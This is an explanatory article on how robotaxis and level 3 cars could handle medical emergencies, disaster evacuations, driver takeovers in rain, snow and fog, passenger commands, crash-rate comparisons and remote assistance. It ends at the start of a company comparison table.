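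This was an easy case for the software, because the passenger had already chosen a hospital as her destination. It doesn't show how well a car would handle a passenger's heart attack on the way to a restaurant. The Los Angeles Times mentions a similar birth in Phoenix. Robotaxi companies don't publish figures on medical emergencies, so outsiders can't tell how often such trips go badly.

A driver-assistance system needs the driver's supervision, so it cannot safely take over the trip if the driver faints. If the driver stops responding, General Motors' Super Cruise brakes to a stop, switches on the hazard lights and contacts the company's OnStar service, which can send help. Some sick drivers have relied on such systems anyway. In 2016, Joshua Neally, a Missouri lawyer with a blocked artery in his lung, let Tesla's Autopilot do most of the driving towards a hospital and steered the last stretch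 himself. He arrived safely, but the car could not have finished the trip if he had lost consciousness.

### An emergency mode, step by step

A robotaxi could combine these separate functions in one emergency mode. The numbers below are illustrative.

1. **Request.** Any passenger can start the mode with a button or by voice, and a remote employee can start it after seeing a passenger collapse. The car confirms aloud and keeps driving until somebody chooses a new plan, unless the passenger asks to stop.
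2. **Human contact.** The car opens a joint call with a support employee and a 911 dispatcher, and sends them its position and route. If no employee answers within 15 seconds, the call to 911 goes ahead anyway.
3. **Wait or drive on.** The dispatcher decides whether the car should stop for an ambulance, meet one on the way or continue to a hospital. If nobody can be reached, the passenger decides.
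4. **Hospital.** The dispatcher picks one that can treat the condition, and the car heads for its emergency entrance.
5. **Driving.** The car takes the fastest legal route and may brake and accelerate harder than usual. It keeps to the speed limit, stops at red lights and avoids flooded or closed roads.
6. **End.** The mode ends when medical staff have the patient, or when the passenger cancels and a human confirms it. The car does not accept another ride before then.

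The limit is 15 seconds because support staff typically answer within 60 seconds, which is slow for someone who has stopped breathing. That typical figure also doesn't show how long riders may wait when conditions are bad. During San Francisco's storm in November 2026, one rider could no longer reach Waymo's support staff. The employee who joins the call also needs the right training, and Waymo already has a US-based team certified to coordinate with emergency responders.

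For the driving step, D'Amato and colleagues draw three boundaries around a car: an outer one for ride comfort, a middle one for the distance it must keep from other road users, and an inner one for a collision. An emergency mode can drop the outer boundary and keep the other two. A sick passenger would put up with firm braking, within limits (a spinal injury would call for gentle braking), but the car should give a cyclist as much room as on any other trip.

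### Waiting for an ambulance or driving on

The choice in step 3 depends on which treatment the passenger needs first. If the robotaxi waits for an ambulance, paramedics arrive after A minutes, spend S minutes at the car and drive T minutes to the hospital, so hospital treatment starts after A + S + T minutes. If the robotaxi drives to the hospital itself, hospital treatment starts after D minutes, the length of that drive.

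Suppose an ambulance is 8 minutes away, its crew needs 15 minutes at the scene, and the drive to the hospital takes 9 minutes by ambulance or 10 by robotaxi. A stroke patient, who usually needs a brain scan before treatment can start, would reach the hospital in 10 minutes by staying in the robotaxi or 32 by waiting for the ambulance. Someone in cardiac arrest needs chest compressions at once and then a defibrillator. Nobody can do proper compressions on the back seat of a moving car, so the car should stop immediately somewhere a companion can lay the patient on the ground and follow the dispatcher's instructions.

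The decision is harder for chest pain without cardiac arrest. The standard American advice is to call 911 and wait, because an ambulance crew can start treatment, alert the hospital and restart the heart if it stops on the way. A robotaxi can only alert the hospital, through its staff. The dispatcher can also send the ambulance and the robotaxi towards each other. If they are 8 minutes apart on the same road, they could meet after about 4 minutes.

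The best evidence for driving on to a hospital comes from patients with gunshot and stab wounds. In 2018, Wandling and colleagues compared about 103,000 such patients in American cities and found that those who arrived in a private vehicle were much less likely to die than those who came by ambulance, even after adjusting for injury severity. Selection probably explains some of the difference, since people who can get into a car may be in better condition than their records show. Still, the result supports going straight to a hospital for heavy bleeding that only a surgeon can stop.

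The nearest hospital may not be able to treat the passenger. Some hospitals have no emergency department, and many cannot treat major injuries or remove a clot from the brain. A passenger who types "hospital" into an app may also pick an office building on the hospital campus, or a main entrance ten minutes' walk from the emergency room. A company could prevent this with a verified list of emergency entrances, each with a place where the car can stop without blocking ambulances. If the right hospital lies outside the area where the car may drive, the passenger has to transfer to an ambulance before the car reaches the boundary.

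### Whether breaking the speed limit would help

A car takes 9.6 minutes to cover 8 km at a steady 50 km/h and 7.4 minutes at 65 km/h. Speeding therefore saves about 2.2 minutes, or less if the car only reaches the next red light sooner.

The usual way to estimate the danger is the power model, which the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson developed from changes in traffic speed. In its best-known form, the number of fatal crashes rises with the fourth power of speed, so raising the speed from 50 to 65 km/h multiplies fatal crashes by (65/50)⁴, or about 2.9.

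The exponent is uncertain, and no single value suits every road. In a 2009 review, Rune Elvik estimated it at 4.1 for rural roads and freeways but 2.6 for urban and residential roads, where the factor would be about 2.0. The confidence interval for the urban estimate ran from 0.3 to 4.9, so a factor close to 1 would also fit the data. Elvik later found that an exponential curve could describe the relationship at least as well. When he and his colleagues updated the estimates in 2019, they again found a strong effect of speed.

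A bigger problem is that the model was fitted to the average speed of all traffic, but an emergency robotaxi would be one fast car among slower ones. In 1997, Kloeden and colleagues compared the speeds of individual cars in injury crashes in Adelaide with those of other cars at the same places. In 60 km/h zones, the risk of an injury crash roughly doubled with each additional 5 km/h and was about ten times as high at 75 km/h as at 60. Their study is closer to the robotaxi's situation, although human drivers who speed may also be reckless in other ways.

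Even a large increase in the death rate adds little risk to a single trip. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or about one for every 17 million trips of 8 km. Multiplying that rate by 2.9 adds about one death per 9 million trips, and multiplying it by ten adds about one per 2 million.

The benefit can be much larger if the passenger's life is in danger. In a 2007 study of about 10,000 life-threatening ambulance cases in England, Nicholl and colleagues found that each additional 10 km to hospital was associated with a death rate roughly one percentage point higher. If distance itself caused those deaths, saving 2.2 minutes, or a little under 2 km at 50 km/h, would save about one life per 500 such trips. The estimates of benefit and risk are both rough, but the benefit of speeding would still be larger if each were wrong by a factor of ten.

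So the factor of 2.9 is a weak argument against speeding for a dying passenger, but there are better ones. Most passengers who feel ill would gain nothing from arriving two minutes sooner, and the additional risk falls partly on pedestrians who have not agreed to it. Companies also have little experience of how their software performs above the speed limit in a city. And some lawful measures save similar amounts of time. Getting an answer from a human in 15 seconds instead of 60 would alone save a third as much time as speeding.

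Studies of ambulances have measured how much time urgent driving saves. In 1995, Hunt and colleagues had an observer repeat 50 ambulance trips to a North Carolina hospital over the same routes without lights or siren. The ambulances were only 43.5 seconds faster on average. Brown and colleagues (2000) found a larger saving, 1 minute 46 seconds, for ambulances driving to patients in Syracuse, New York.

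Watanabe and colleagues (2019) compared crash rates using records of about 19 million American emergency responses. With a patient on board, ambulances had 17.1 crashes per 100,000 trips when they used lights and sirens and 7.0 when they did not. On the way to the patient, the rates were much closer, at 5.4 and 4.6. Crews use lights and sirens on some kinds of trips and not others, so the lights and sirens may not explain the whole gap. But these ambulances had trained drivers, and other traffic had a duty to make way for them. A robotaxi making the same manoeuvres without a siren would save less time and surprise more people.

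A limited exception could still be worth testing, in which the car speeds moderately on roads with few pedestrians after a dispatcher has confirmed that the passenger's life is in danger. This would need a change in the law, so the mode above keeps to the speed limit.

### The necessity defence

A human driver who speeds to a hospital may have a legal excuse. D'Amato and colleagues cite People v. Morris, a 1987 California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital. Judge Yegan wrote in that case that a citizen need not "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". A driver who claims this excuse admits the offence and argues that there was no reasonable alternative. A judge or jury then decides whether the facts support the argument.

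Florida's standard jury instructions set six conditions. Each one raises a question that a programmer would have to answer before the trip.

| The driver must show that ... | What the software would need |
|---|---|
| he or she reasonably believed there was an emergency, and had not caused it intentionally | A test for believing a passenger who has only pressed a button |
| it threatened significant harm to someone | A list of conditions that count |
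| the harm was real and imminent | A time limit, in minutes |
| there was no other reasonable way to avoid it | The position of the nearest free ambulance |
| he or she broke the law in order to avoid it | A rule for when the speeding must end |
| the harm avoided outweighs the harm caused | A value for the risk to everyone else on the road |

A jury can answer these questions because it judges one driver, with the help of witnesses and medical records. A programmer has to write a definition of "reasonable" that will work for the next thousand drivers, without knowing any of the passengers.

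*Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) explains that people can decide during a drive whether an exception applies, and may take the chance of a fine into account, whereas a driverless car's general rules have to exist when the company builds the system. In the paper's simulation of UK junction rules, monitoring software records possible violations, and a separate program later judges whether each one is punishable or falls under an exception. This imitates a court well, but it doesn't solve how the car should decide whether to speed, because the judgement comes after the car has acted.

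A company would also have a weaker claim to the defence than a frightened husband, because the defence exists for people who face sudden danger and have no time to ask permission. The company would have planned the violation months earlier and could have asked lawmakers to allow it. The passenger cannot easily take the blame either. At levels 4 and 5, Sartor and colleagues place most of the liability on manufacturers and programmers.

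D'Amato and colleagues avoid these problems by letting a car break traffic law only to prevent or soften an imminent collision. A car can detect that danger by measuring its distance to another vehicle, but it has no such measurement for a heart attack. However, their rule excludes trips like the one in the case they quote. Without a change in the law, a car with a dying passenger would have to wait at every red light, even on an empty road at 3 a.m.

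Lawmakers can settle such questions in advance, as they have for ambulances. California exempts an emergency vehicle from speed limits when it is responding to an emergency, shows a red light and sounds its siren as necessary. A similar law for robotaxis could replace the vague test of reasonable belief with a dispatcher's recorded confirmation, which software can check.

### False alarms and false claims

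So far, the main problem with robotaxi emergencies has been false alarms, mostly from passengers who did not ask for help. In Waymo's first nine months in Austin, the city recorded 99 "sleepers", passengers who fall asleep and do not respond when a remote employee speaks to them through the car's speakers, according to the Los Angeles Times. Company protocols often then require a 911 call. If the employee cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the incident as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of the calls end with a trip to the hospital.

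That 3% would be about three of the 99 passengers, so ignoring sleepers would be unsafe. The current procedure can also be slow. Ditto Kasendar, a Los Angeles rider, woke to find firefighters at the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended. He was fine, but they would have been too late to help someone who had stopped breathing when the trip ended.

Better information would reduce both problems. Cabin radar can detect the small chest movements of breathing, and some carmakers already use it to find children left in cars. A company could use it to answer the dispatcher's question within seconds. If the passenger is breathing normally, the car could sound a louder alarm and check again a few minutes later. If the radar detects no breathing, the company would call an ambulance at once. Someone who has taken an overdose may breathe slowly for a while before stopping, so the checks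 should continue even after a normal reading.

Whether passengers deliberately make false claims depends on what they can gain. In the mode described above, a liar gets a conversation with a dispatcher and a ride to an emergency room, neither of which helps someone who is merely late for a flight. If the mode also let the car speed, such passengers would have a reason to lie, and the company would need a much stricter check.

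Staff should start helping before checking whether a request is genuine. If one ride in 10,000 led to an emergency request, a fleet giving 400,000 rides a week would receive 40 requests. At ten minutes of staff time each, answering them all would take less than seven hours a week. Asking passengers to prove that they are ill would save some of that time but could turn away someone who can't speak clearly because of a stroke.

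Afterwards, an employee can review the recording and warn or suspend a rider who invented an emergency. Knowingly making a false emergency report is a crime in California, and the app could display a notice of this without threatening anyone who makes an honest mistake. A limit on requests would be unfair to people with epilepsy or severe allergies, who may have several real emergencies in a year. An automatic fee would also be a bad idea, because a person with chest pain might hesitate to press the button.

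### Evacuating people from a fire or storm

Waymo generally tries to keep its cars away from disasters. Its safety plan, which covers natural disasters, hostile crowds and sudden road closures, lists avoidance as the first means of protection. When one car meets an unplanned closure, the company can quickly route the others around the area. This is sensible for passengers on ordinary trips, but it removes a way out for people without cars in a neighbourhood that is about to burn.

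The 2% threshold for weather pauses depends on a needless pause doing little harm. During an evacuation, such a pause may leave someone in the path of a fire. If that is as harmful as sending a car that gets stuck, the threshold rises to 50%.

However, robotaxis shouldn't necessarily keep driving into a fire zone until everyone is out. Each car has to drive in empty to carry people out, and it takes up road space that fire engines need. Moving 40 people takes one bus or, at two per car, 20 robotaxis. Cars can also block the road. In January 2025, people fleeing the Palisades fire in Los Angeles abandoned so many cars that a bulldozer had to push them aside.

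Robotaxis are most useful early in an evacuation. In California, an evacuation warning means that people who need more time should leave, and an evacuation order closes the area to the public. During a warning, a company could suspend ordinary trips nearby and send cars to people who want to leave, taking them only as far as a shelter or a bus so that each car can return sooner. After an order, the company should send no more cars in unless officials ask for them, and cars already inside the area should take their passengers out. A company that expects to pause service should announce it early enough for riders to make other plans, as Waymo did the day before its second pause in November 2026.

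**Leaving the usual area.** A car's app may refuse a destination that the law allows. In November 2025, California's DMV approved driverless operation in large new parts of northern and southern California, including Sacramento and San Diego, according to the Waymo plan. The company opens this territory in stages, after checking its system there. It could prepare a few evacuation routes through the approved but unopened parts and use them only in a disaster. Beyond the approved area, a car would need the regulator's permission, preferably obtained before fire season. California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, so its cars also cannot use the fastest routes out of most cities.

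**Contraflow lanes.** In a large evacuation, officials may reverse a road's inbound lanes so that all lanes lead out, as Louisiana did before Hurricane Katrina in 2005. A robotaxi may classify a reversed lane as the wrong side of the road, because its map gives the opposite direction, the signs face away and the ramps point backwards. It should therefore enter one only if an official message has reversed the lane's direction in its map and its cameras detect cones or an officer at the entrance. It should not enter just because the car ahead did, since that driver may be making a mistake that could cause a head-on crash. The message must also specify where the reversed section ends, or the car may meet oncoming traffic there.

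**Low battery.** An electric car's battery drains in a traffic jam even when the car barely moves. Suppose driving uses 0.2 kWh per kilometre, and the computers, sensors and air conditioning use 3 kW. A 60 km trip then uses 15 kWh at 60 km/h, but 30 kWh at 10 km/h because it takes six hours. A car with 22 kWh left could finish the trip on a normal day but would run out about 16 km short in the jam. The company should base its range estimates on evacuation traffic. It should also charge the whole fleet as soon as a warning looks likely, because the storm or fire may cut power to its depots.

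Mobile networks can fail in an emergency, as they did in Lahaina, Hawaii, during the fire of August 2023. Without a signal, the passenger's app and the car's link to support staff may both stop working. Even with a signal, more cars may need help at once than staff can handle. After San Francisco's blackout in December 2025, people had to move more than 60 stranded Waymos, according to the Los Angeles Times.

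Before it picks anyone up, an evacuating car should therefore download a destination, several routes, the locations of reversed lanes and a rule for crossing junctions with dead traffic lights. It also needs recorded instructions for its passengers. In its rider rules, Waymo asks passengers to follow instructions from the screen or support staff in an emergency and to stay in the car unless they urgently need to get out. If the car gets permanently stuck near a fire and passengers can't reach support staff, the screen has to show them which way to walk.

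## Giving control to a person in the car

A robotaxi passenger cannot take over the driving, even if the car is stalled and nobody answers the support line. But in a level 3 car, the person in the driver's seat is expected to take over when the system requests it. Bad weather is one of the most likely reasons for a takeover request, and it also makes taking over harder.

### What happens in a takeover

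Suppose the driver is reading a tablet when a stationary car blocks the lane ahead. The system sounds an alarm and displays a message. The driver has to notice the warning, look up, put both hands on the wheel and a foot near the pedals, work out what is wrong, and steer or brake smoothly enough to avoid causing a second problem. These stages overlap, and drivers can finish the physical ones well before they understand the scene.

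Li, Blythe and colleagues (2022), in *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, timed this sequence in a simulator with 76 drivers aged 20 to 81, who read aloud from a tablet until the request came. On average, the drivers had their hands, feet and eyes in position after 2.6 seconds, first turned the wheel or pressed a pedal after 4.0 seconds, and signalled a lane change after 13.7 seconds. Some may have taken their time because they had 20 seconds before reaching the stationary car. Even so, a system that treats hands on the wheel as proof of readiness may hand control to someone who has not yet decided what to do.

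Drivers take even longer to start driving steadily. In a 2014 simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to settle their steering after the automation handed over control. Alms and Wagner (2026) note that control can worsen briefly even when the handover is not an emergency.

### How much warning drivers need

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2° or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject and cites an analysis of 520 cases in which the mean time was 2.72 seconds, though the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars, the average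 was only about 1.1 seconds. Those drivers were mostly trained testers who were already watching the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a tablet would take over.

The spread in takeover times matters more than the average because a few drivers take far longer than the rest. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. A warning only long enough for the average driver would end before the slowest drivers had taken over, leaving nobody driving the car.

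Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds to take control. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), people in a simulator at Delft University of Technology did a memory task at 100 km/h until they were asked to take over, 7 seconds before the car would reach a collision ahead. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) used the same interval in nine scenarios that varied the traffic and the side task. Each request came within a minute of the automation starting, and the participants knew to expect one, whereas a commuter may have been reading for an hour. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) acknowledges that reaction times may be shorter in simulators than on real roads for this reason.

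Liang and colleagues doubt that 7 seconds is enough. The studies they compare recommend between 5 and 15 seconds, which typically leaves the driver about 6 seconds after their first input to understand the scene and act. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the particular driver will need and then add a buffer. If the request comes very early, however, a driver who sees nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm.

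Some cars on the road give far less warning. In tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two real vehicles faced situations their steering could not handle, and they requested a takeover only about half a second before leaving their lanes. This warning helps only a driver who is already watching the road and holding the wheel.

### Takeovers in rain, snow and fog

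In Li and colleagues' study, each driver took over from the car in four kinds of simulated weather, on either a city road or a motorway. In the table, a near-collision means coming within 1.5 seconds of impact, and a hasty takeover means using the controls before hands, feet and eyes were all in position.

| Weather | Visibility | Hasty takeovers (of 76) | Collisions and near-collisions (of 76) |
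|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,000 m | 3 | 1 |
| Rain | 400 m | 7 | 1 |
| Snow | 200 m | 15 | 23 |
| Fog | 100 m | 15 | 50 |

(The paper's text gives a total of 40 collisions and near-collisions, but its own counts add up to 75. The 40 matches the total for hasty takeovers and is probably a copying error.)

The drivers had 20 seconds to take over in every condition. But at 60 mph, the higher of the two speeds in the experiment, fog hid the stationary car until it was 3.7 seconds away. Drivers had plenty of time to take the wheel before then, but they had nothing to react to yet. Slowing down at once would have helped, yet 55 of the 76 drivers in fog only steered. The simulated system also kept its speed. A real one could brake gently as it issues the takeover request, though Alms and Wagner point out that frequent slowing of this kind disturbs the vehicles behind in dense traffic.

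A second experiment seems to contradict these results. Peng, Chen and Chen (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, had 30 people watch videos while a simulated car followed another at 80 km/h, either in clear air or in light fog with 140 m of visibility. Over 540 takeovers, the fog had no significant effect on how quickly they responded. But the car in front was never more than 4 seconds (about 89 m) ahead when drivers were asked to take over, so they could see it even in the fog. The most likely explanation is that fog does harm mainly by hiding the hazard, and much less by slowing the driver's movements.

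Neither simulator could fully reproduce a slippery road. Someone who takes over in real snow after an hour of reading has had no chance to feel the tyres' grip.

### Why a handover in fog has to start before the fog

At 100 km/h, a car travels about 194 m during a 7-second takeover. In fog with 60 m of visibility, a stationary car comes into view 2.2 seconds before impact. A driver who takes the average 2.72 seconds to touch the controls would hit it before touching them. Even an instant response would be too late, because braking takes about 98 m on a wet road.

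The handover therefore has to be complete before the car reaches the fog. Allowing 25.7 seconds for a slow driver to take over and another 40 for the steering to settle, the handover takes about 66 seconds, during which the car travels 1.8 km. Lidar and car radar do not reach that far, and a camera may not pick out a fog bank at night. The request to take over therefore has to be based on a forecast, a map of places where fog often forms, a roadside visibility sensor or a report from a car ahead.

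Starting this early also leaves distance to pull over or exit if the driver does not respond. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a simulator study in which some drivers had permission to sleep, used a 30-second takeover request. The backrest rose, a tone sounded every 5 seconds and then continuously, and at the end the car stopped. At 100 km/h, a car travels 833 m in 30 seconds, which leaves about 1 km of clear road for finding a shoulder or an exit.

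Fog forecasts are often wrong, and drivers who have answered three needless requests to take over may ignore the fourth. A gentler first notice could help. *When there is no rush to take over* tested a three-stage request (information, warning and command) with 32 drivers whose automation was due to end at a freeway exit. A car approaching forecast fog could mention it 5 km ahead, warn the driver at 2 km if a second source confirms it, and only then issue the command. Because fog can move, the system would have to keep correcting the distances.

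Today's driver-assistance systems can hand over control with much less notice. A Canadian Tesla owner quoted in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) said that when snow covers the cameras, Autopilot "will sometimes abruptly disable itself". Drivers using Autopilot are already supposed to be watching the road, unlike a driver in a level 3 car, who may be reading.

Even after a perfectly timed handover, the driver can see only 60 m ahead. Fog that is too thick for the system may well be too thick for a person. Li and colleagues suggest that level 4 cars, which can protect themselves when the driver cannot respond, would be safer in snow and fog. For a level 3 car, leaving the motorway before the fog may be better than continuing with either the system or the person driving.

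### Mode confusion and loss of practice

Mode confusion means that the driver is wrong about what the automation is doing. Suppose a car has a level 3 mode, in which the driver may read, and a level 2 mode, in which the driver must watch the road. If rain makes the car drop from level 3 to level 2, it still steers itself and feels the same. A driver who misses the change on the display will keep reading, and nobody will be watching for hazards.

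Pilots have confused autopilot modes with fatal results. In January 1992 an Airbus flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought it likely that the crew had meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times as steep. For a car, the simplest protection is to have fewer modes. A level 3 system that reaches its limits should hand over control completely or make a safe stop, and should never switch to a mode that looks the same but needs supervision.

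Drivers also lose practice, which happens more slowly and is harder to measure. If the system drives on ordinary days and hands over in snow, its owner will practise only in the worst conditions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in a 1983 paper on industrial control rooms, arguing that automation leaves people the hardest tasks and takes away the easy ones that kept them in practice.

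The best evidence again comes from aviation. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation turned off. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and working out what to do next. If drivers are similar, they will still be able to steer after years of automation but may misjudge how much room they need on a wet road. *Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover* (2026) compares 26 novices with 25 experienced drivers, but neither group represents someone with twenty years of experience and no recent practice. A car could prompt its owner to practice by driving for an hour a month in light rain, though this would add some risk during that hour.

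### Accidental and panicked overrides

A person can also take control without a request from the system. In the level 3 simulator used in *Highly automated driving*, a driver responded to a takeover request by pressing a pedal, turning the wheel or pushing a button. Having several ways to take over saves time in an emergency, but if they also work without a request, a knee against the wheel or a shoe on the pedal could end the automation by accident.

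In June 2018, according to press reports, the only person in a Waymo test car fell asleep on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and switched the software off by touching the accelerator. The car then hit the central barrier, but he was unhurt.

Four months later, another Waymo test driver in the same city took over on purpose because a car was moving into his lane. He steered away from it and hit a motorcyclist coming up on the other side. Waymo later claimed that its simulations showed the software would have avoided the crash. Nobody outside the company could check this, but it is plausible, because cameras and lidar cover every direction at once while a frightened person looks at one threat. In Li and colleagues' study, hasty takeovers also increased from 3 in clear weather to 15 in fog, when drivers could see least.

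UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a driver's steering to exceed a threshold before it overrides the system, so that accidental contact does not. It also says the system may weaken a steering input that would cause an imminent collision. This second provision is hard to implement well, because software that has misclassified a flooded lane as clear could resist a driver who is steering onto the hard shoulder to avoid the water. The override threshold should be lower for braking than for steering, because needless braking usually does less harm than a needless swerve.

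### Commands that leave the driving to the system

Somebody who distrusts the car can sometimes give it a command such as "pull over" or "avoid this road" instead of driving it. These commands change the destination or route but leave the steering to the system, which can check them before acting. They also work for passengers who are blind, drunk or too young to drive.

| Command | What the person needs | Likely harm if the person is wrong |
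|---|---|---|
| Full manual control | A licence, recent practice and a clear view | A crash within seconds |
| "Pull over" | A reason to stop | A needless stop, possibly in a dangerous place |
| "Avoid this road" | Knowledge of one road | A longer trip |

"Avoid this road" could be the most useful of the three commands in a storm. A resident may know that an underpass floods after ten minutes of rain, even if no map shows it. Waymo's passenger safety plan describes no such control, although a passenger can get part of the effect by changing the destination. The route planner could treat the command as a ban on one road for one trip. Passengers should be able to add bans but never lift the company's, and the planner should reject a ban that would force the car onto a riskier road.

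A request to pull over requires more judgement from the system. A passenger who panics in fog on a motorway may ask to stop where other traffic is most likely to hit the car from behind. Metro operators have faced a similar problem. On many trains the passenger alarm now alerts the driver, who normally continues to the next station because help can reach people more easily there. A robotaxi could similarly drive on to the next exit and tell the passenger how long that will take.

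Zoox's robotaxi and Tesla's Cybercab have no steering wheel or pedals, so their passengers have only these commands, a call to support staff and the door handle. Passengers lose little, because they were never allowed to drive a robotaxi anyway, and they cannot steer the car by accident. But if the car is stuck in rising water, an employee or a firefighter cannot get in and drive it out, so somebody has to tow it, push it or drive it remotely. The owner of a private car without a steering wheel also could not use it on a morning when the snow exceeds its operating limits.

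### Giving control to the safer driver

One apparently sensible rule gives control to whichever driver, human or machine, is safer in the present conditions. *Controlling Driving Modes of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Gordon, Kozloski and colleagues, 2023), a US patent from a family that goes back to 2015, describes this rule. The car's computer compares its own competence on the road in the current weather with the competence recorded in the human driver's profile, and gives control to the more competent of the two.

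The rule leaves out the danger of the handover itself. Let r_m and r_h be the chance of a crash per kilometre with the machine and the human driving, L the length of the bad stretch in kilometres, and H the chance that the handover causes a crash. Handing over is safer only if r_h × L + H is less than r_m × L, which means

L > H / (r_m − r_h)

Suppose, for illustration, that in heavy rain the machine would have 3 crashes per million kilometres and the driver 2, and that 10 in a million handovers end in a crash. A handover then reduces the risk of a crash only if the heavy rain continues for more than 10 km. A system that followed the patent's comparison literally would hand over control even for 3 km of heavy rain, making the trip more dangerous.

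Measuring the driver's competence is even harder. A company can pool data from a whole fleet to assess the machine, but a person who drives 15,000 km a year would need more than 60 years to cover a million kilometres, and hardly any of them would be in a blizzard. The car would have to rely on indirect signs, such as harsh braking, recorded mostly in good weather. It would also have to detect whether the driver is tired today.

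A rule that gives control to the better driver, whether the person or the system, also puts one of them in control when neither is fit to continue. On ice or in very thick fog, the car needs a minimum standard that either driver must meet, and it needs to stop safely if neither meets it. With those additions, the rule is useful mainly for planning. For example, the system can decide at the start of a trip that the person will drive the mountain pass, and leave plenty of time for the change.

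The legal challenge to the patent has not tested any of this, and a patent doesn't have to show that its method is safe in any case. Granite Vehicle Ventures sued Tesla for patent infringement in December 2024, and in May 2025 Tesla asked the US Patent and Trademark Office to review the patent's validity. According to Tesla's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the office refused because it expected the trial to take place before it could finish the review. A federal appeals court declined to intervene in February 2026, and the trial has since moved to June 2028. In July 2026, Tesla asked the Supreme Court to decide whether courts may review such refusals at all. The petition was still pending in late August, when Unified Patents (2026), an organisation that contests patents, filed a brief in support.

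### What crash comparisons can settle

Robotaxi crash rates are the broadest evidence on whether a person or the software drives more safely, but much of this evidence comes from the companies. Waymo employees wrote most of the peer-reviewed papers behind earlier versions of the company's claim of 82% fewer injury crashes. A 2024 study with the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Insurance claims are a better check because the people who file them do not work for Waymo, but Waymo staff also co-wrote that study.

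Independent research also suggests that automated cars are safer, but with less certainty. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's figure of 68% fewer crashes covers a different set of crashes from Waymo's 82%, so the difference does not show that either is wrong. In 2024, Abdel-Aty and Ding of the University of Central Florida compared about 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assistance vehicles with about 35,000 crashes of ordinary cars. The automated cars did better in most situations, but their odds of a crash were about five times as high at dawn and dusk and twice as high in turns. The study had no mileage data, so it can show which situations are overrepresented among the crashes but not how often a car crashes per mile.

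Crash rates also leave out failures that don't cause a collision, such as those that led to California's freeway ban. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that three Waymos drove into an active closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. They hit nothing, but the California DMV still found "an imminent hazard to public safety". Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison, since human drivers at the national average would have caused only about three in Waymo's 270 million miles.

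The weather creates a small bias in the overall figures. Suppose 2% of human driving takes place in severe weather, where the crash rate is five times as high. This raises the human average by 8%, so a fleet that parks in such weather would look about 7% safer without driving any better. That is far too little to explain a reduction of 82%. The lack of data from severe weather, which Waymo faces in Denver, is a larger problem.

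Filling this gap would take years. If human drivers have 5 injury crashes per million miles in snow, a fleet would need to drive 600,000 snowy miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that it is safer. A hundred robotaxis, each driving 150 miles a day on ten snowy days each winter, would need four winters to cover that distance. Even then, the comparison would be with people who had been driving all along, while someone who takes over at the car's request in a snowstorm may have been reading a few seconds earlier.

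## Help from remote employees

When a robotaxi's software cannot decide what to do, the company relies on an employee who may be thousands of kilometres away. On an ordinary day, few cars need help at once, and Waymo claims that its employees answer in seconds. During a storm or a blackout, hundreds of cars can need help at the same time.

### Advice and remote driving

Remote assistance leaves the automated driving system in control, whereas remote driving gives the employee control of the steering and brakes. A 2023 industry guideline makes the same distinction. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks and led work on the guideline, told Senator Markey that nobody can steer its trucks remotely. If no employee answers a request, the truck performs a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway.

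The difference between advising a car and driving it remotely matters most when something goes wrong. If the signal drops while an employee is giving advice, the car's software is still driving, but if it drops during remote driving, nobody is driving until the software takes over again. An adviser can also help one car and move on to the next within seconds, while a remote driver has to stay with one car until it is out of trouble. But a car whose own software has failed can't use advice and needs a remote driver or a tow truck.

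Some practices come close to remote driving. May Mobility, another company that answered Markey, lets its staff approve manoeuvres outside the car's normal behaviour, much as Germany's technical supervisors do. The software must still validate the manoeuvre and can delay or reject it, but an employee who suggests a path around an obstacle strongly influences where the car goes.

### One request, step by step

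Waymo has programmed its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. If the software cannot tell whether the lights have lost power or the cameras have missed a lit one, it sends video and a question. Waymo's system then assigns the request to an available employee whom the company has certified for that type of question.

The employee looks at the video and answers while the software stays in control and keeps working on the problem. In its letter to Markey, Waymo wrote that the software resolves the "vast majority" of requests by itself before an answer arrives. For example, a van blocking the lane may drive off.

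Before acting on an employee's answer, the software checks it against what the sensors currently detect. In one case Waymo describes, an employee suggested a route just as a cyclist was about to ride into it, and the car waited until the road was clear. Once the car has moved on, the employee returns to a pool and takes the next request, which may come from another city.

This check can catch advice that would cause a collision. It is much weaker when the answer is a fact that the software could not determine, which is often why the software sent the question.

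### What Waymo, Tesla and Zoox disclose

The details in the table come from the companies' letters and from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry.

| | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
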